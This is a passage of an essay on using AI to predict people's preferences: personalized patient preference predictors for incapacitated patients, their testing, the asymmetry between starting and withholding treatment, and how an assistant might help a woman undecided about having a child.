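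Critics objected that a prediction from demographic facts ignores the patient's own reasons. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) instead proposed training a language model on material such as the patient's emails, health records and questionnaire answers. Nobody has yet fully tested such a system, but in a related study, *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng found that GPT-4, now an old model, predicted people's choices between treatments about 70% of the time from a sample of their other choices. In one experiment its accuracy rose from 53% with five sample choices to 64% with ten, then levelled off. The National University of Singapore's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype that learns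 from their answers to invented scenarios, but doesn't say how many people took part.

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues against the personalized version as follows:

1. Either the patient's records contain something he said that bears on the decision, or they don't.
2. If they do, his family should read it themselves. Training a model on it strips out when he said it, to whom, and whether he was joking.
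3. If they don't, the model falls back on what people in general tend to say, while sounding like him.
4. So the model is either unnecessary or misleading.

Marchegiani proposes a search tool that finds the patient's relevant statements and shows them word for word, with their dates and sources.

The first premise is too simple. A man may never have mentioned ventilators, but have refused a carer, hated being driven anywhere, and visited a paralysed friend every week for years. Together these facts are evidence of what he would want, though not conclusive, and a model might weigh them better than his daughter can. But his family can't easily check how the model weighed them. A search tool that showed the family all three facts would give them most of the benefit with less risk of false confidence. A predictor may also end up working much like a search tool. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising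 Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical predictor that supports its answer with an email the patient wrote in 1990, which relatives could then judge for themselves.

A harder problem is that nobody can check the prediction afterwards. If doctors withhold treatment and the patient dies, they can't ask him whether he wanted that. Earp and colleagues add that if he recovers, his answer may differ from what he would have said before. They suggest testing predictors on healthy people's answers to hypothetical cases. This is probably the best available method, but it tests what people expect to want, not what they want when the time comes.

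Doctors can also correct one mistake more easily than the other. If they start a treatment, they can often stop it later, when they know more about the patient's chances or his family has found an old letter about his wishes. If they withhold life support and he dies, they can't reverse the decision. Doctors should therefore require more support for an uncertain prediction that he would refuse than for an equally uncertain prediction that he would accept. The exception is a patient who dreaded the treatment itself, since even a few weeks on a ventilator would seriously harm him.

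It would be better to make the prediction while the patient can still correct it. Earp and colleagues report that two of their critics suggested a predictor could draft a person's instructions for her to edit and approve. She would then correct any wrong guesses she noticed. She would need to review the draft from time to time, because her values may change. A participant in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), a study of AI agents for planning medical care in advance, said she wouldn't care in the same way at 88.

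For a patient who left no instructions and has no relatives, even a prediction from a survey is probably better than a doctor's guess. If the patient has relatives, the prediction should be one piece of evidence for them to consider. It might also spare them some of the guilt that the American parents felt after deciding about life support.

### Whether to have a child

The considerations in the table conflict when the choice is parenthood. Suppose the young woman is now thirty-four, doesn't know whether she wants a child, and asks her assistant.

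She would live with the result for decades. In the café example, that was a reason to try the option and ignore a discouraging forecast. But here she can't return to her old life if she is unhappy, and a child would suffer from the mistake too, so a prediction is more valuable and a wrong one is more harmful.

Since she can't try parenthood first, other people's reports should help her more than they would in choosing a café. But the assistant has little evidence of how she in particular would react. Although it may have records of how she felt about hundreds of songs and dinners, she has never done anything much like raising a child. Parents' reports are also biased, because a mother who regrets having children may not admit it, even in a survey.

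Her tastes will probably change as well. The assistant could safely predict that she would come to love a child of her own but, as with L. A. Paul's vampires, that wouldn't settle whether she should have one.

Waiting doesn't resolve the conflict either. At twenty-four she could have put off the decision for five years and still had much the same choice, but at thirty-four she gradually loses the choice by waiting. Option value is then a reason to find out what she can soon rather than delay.

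The assistant can still help with parts of the question. It can estimate what childcare would cost in her city and how much her income might fall. It can find people who were as unsure as she is, including some who decided against having children, and report how their accounts differ instead of averaging them. It can also suggest that she look after her sister's baby for a week, which would tell her something about broken nights and her own patience, though not much about how she would feel about her own child.

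An assistant shouldn't volunteer a score to a woman deciding whether to have a child. A 7.4 for parenthood would look as reliable as a 7.4 for a restaurant, and if she decided against having a child because of it, she could never find out that it was wrong. But if she asks directly whether she would be happier, refusing to answer would be patronizing. The assistant should tell her what it expects, how wide the range is, and that almost none of the estimate is based on what it knows about her.
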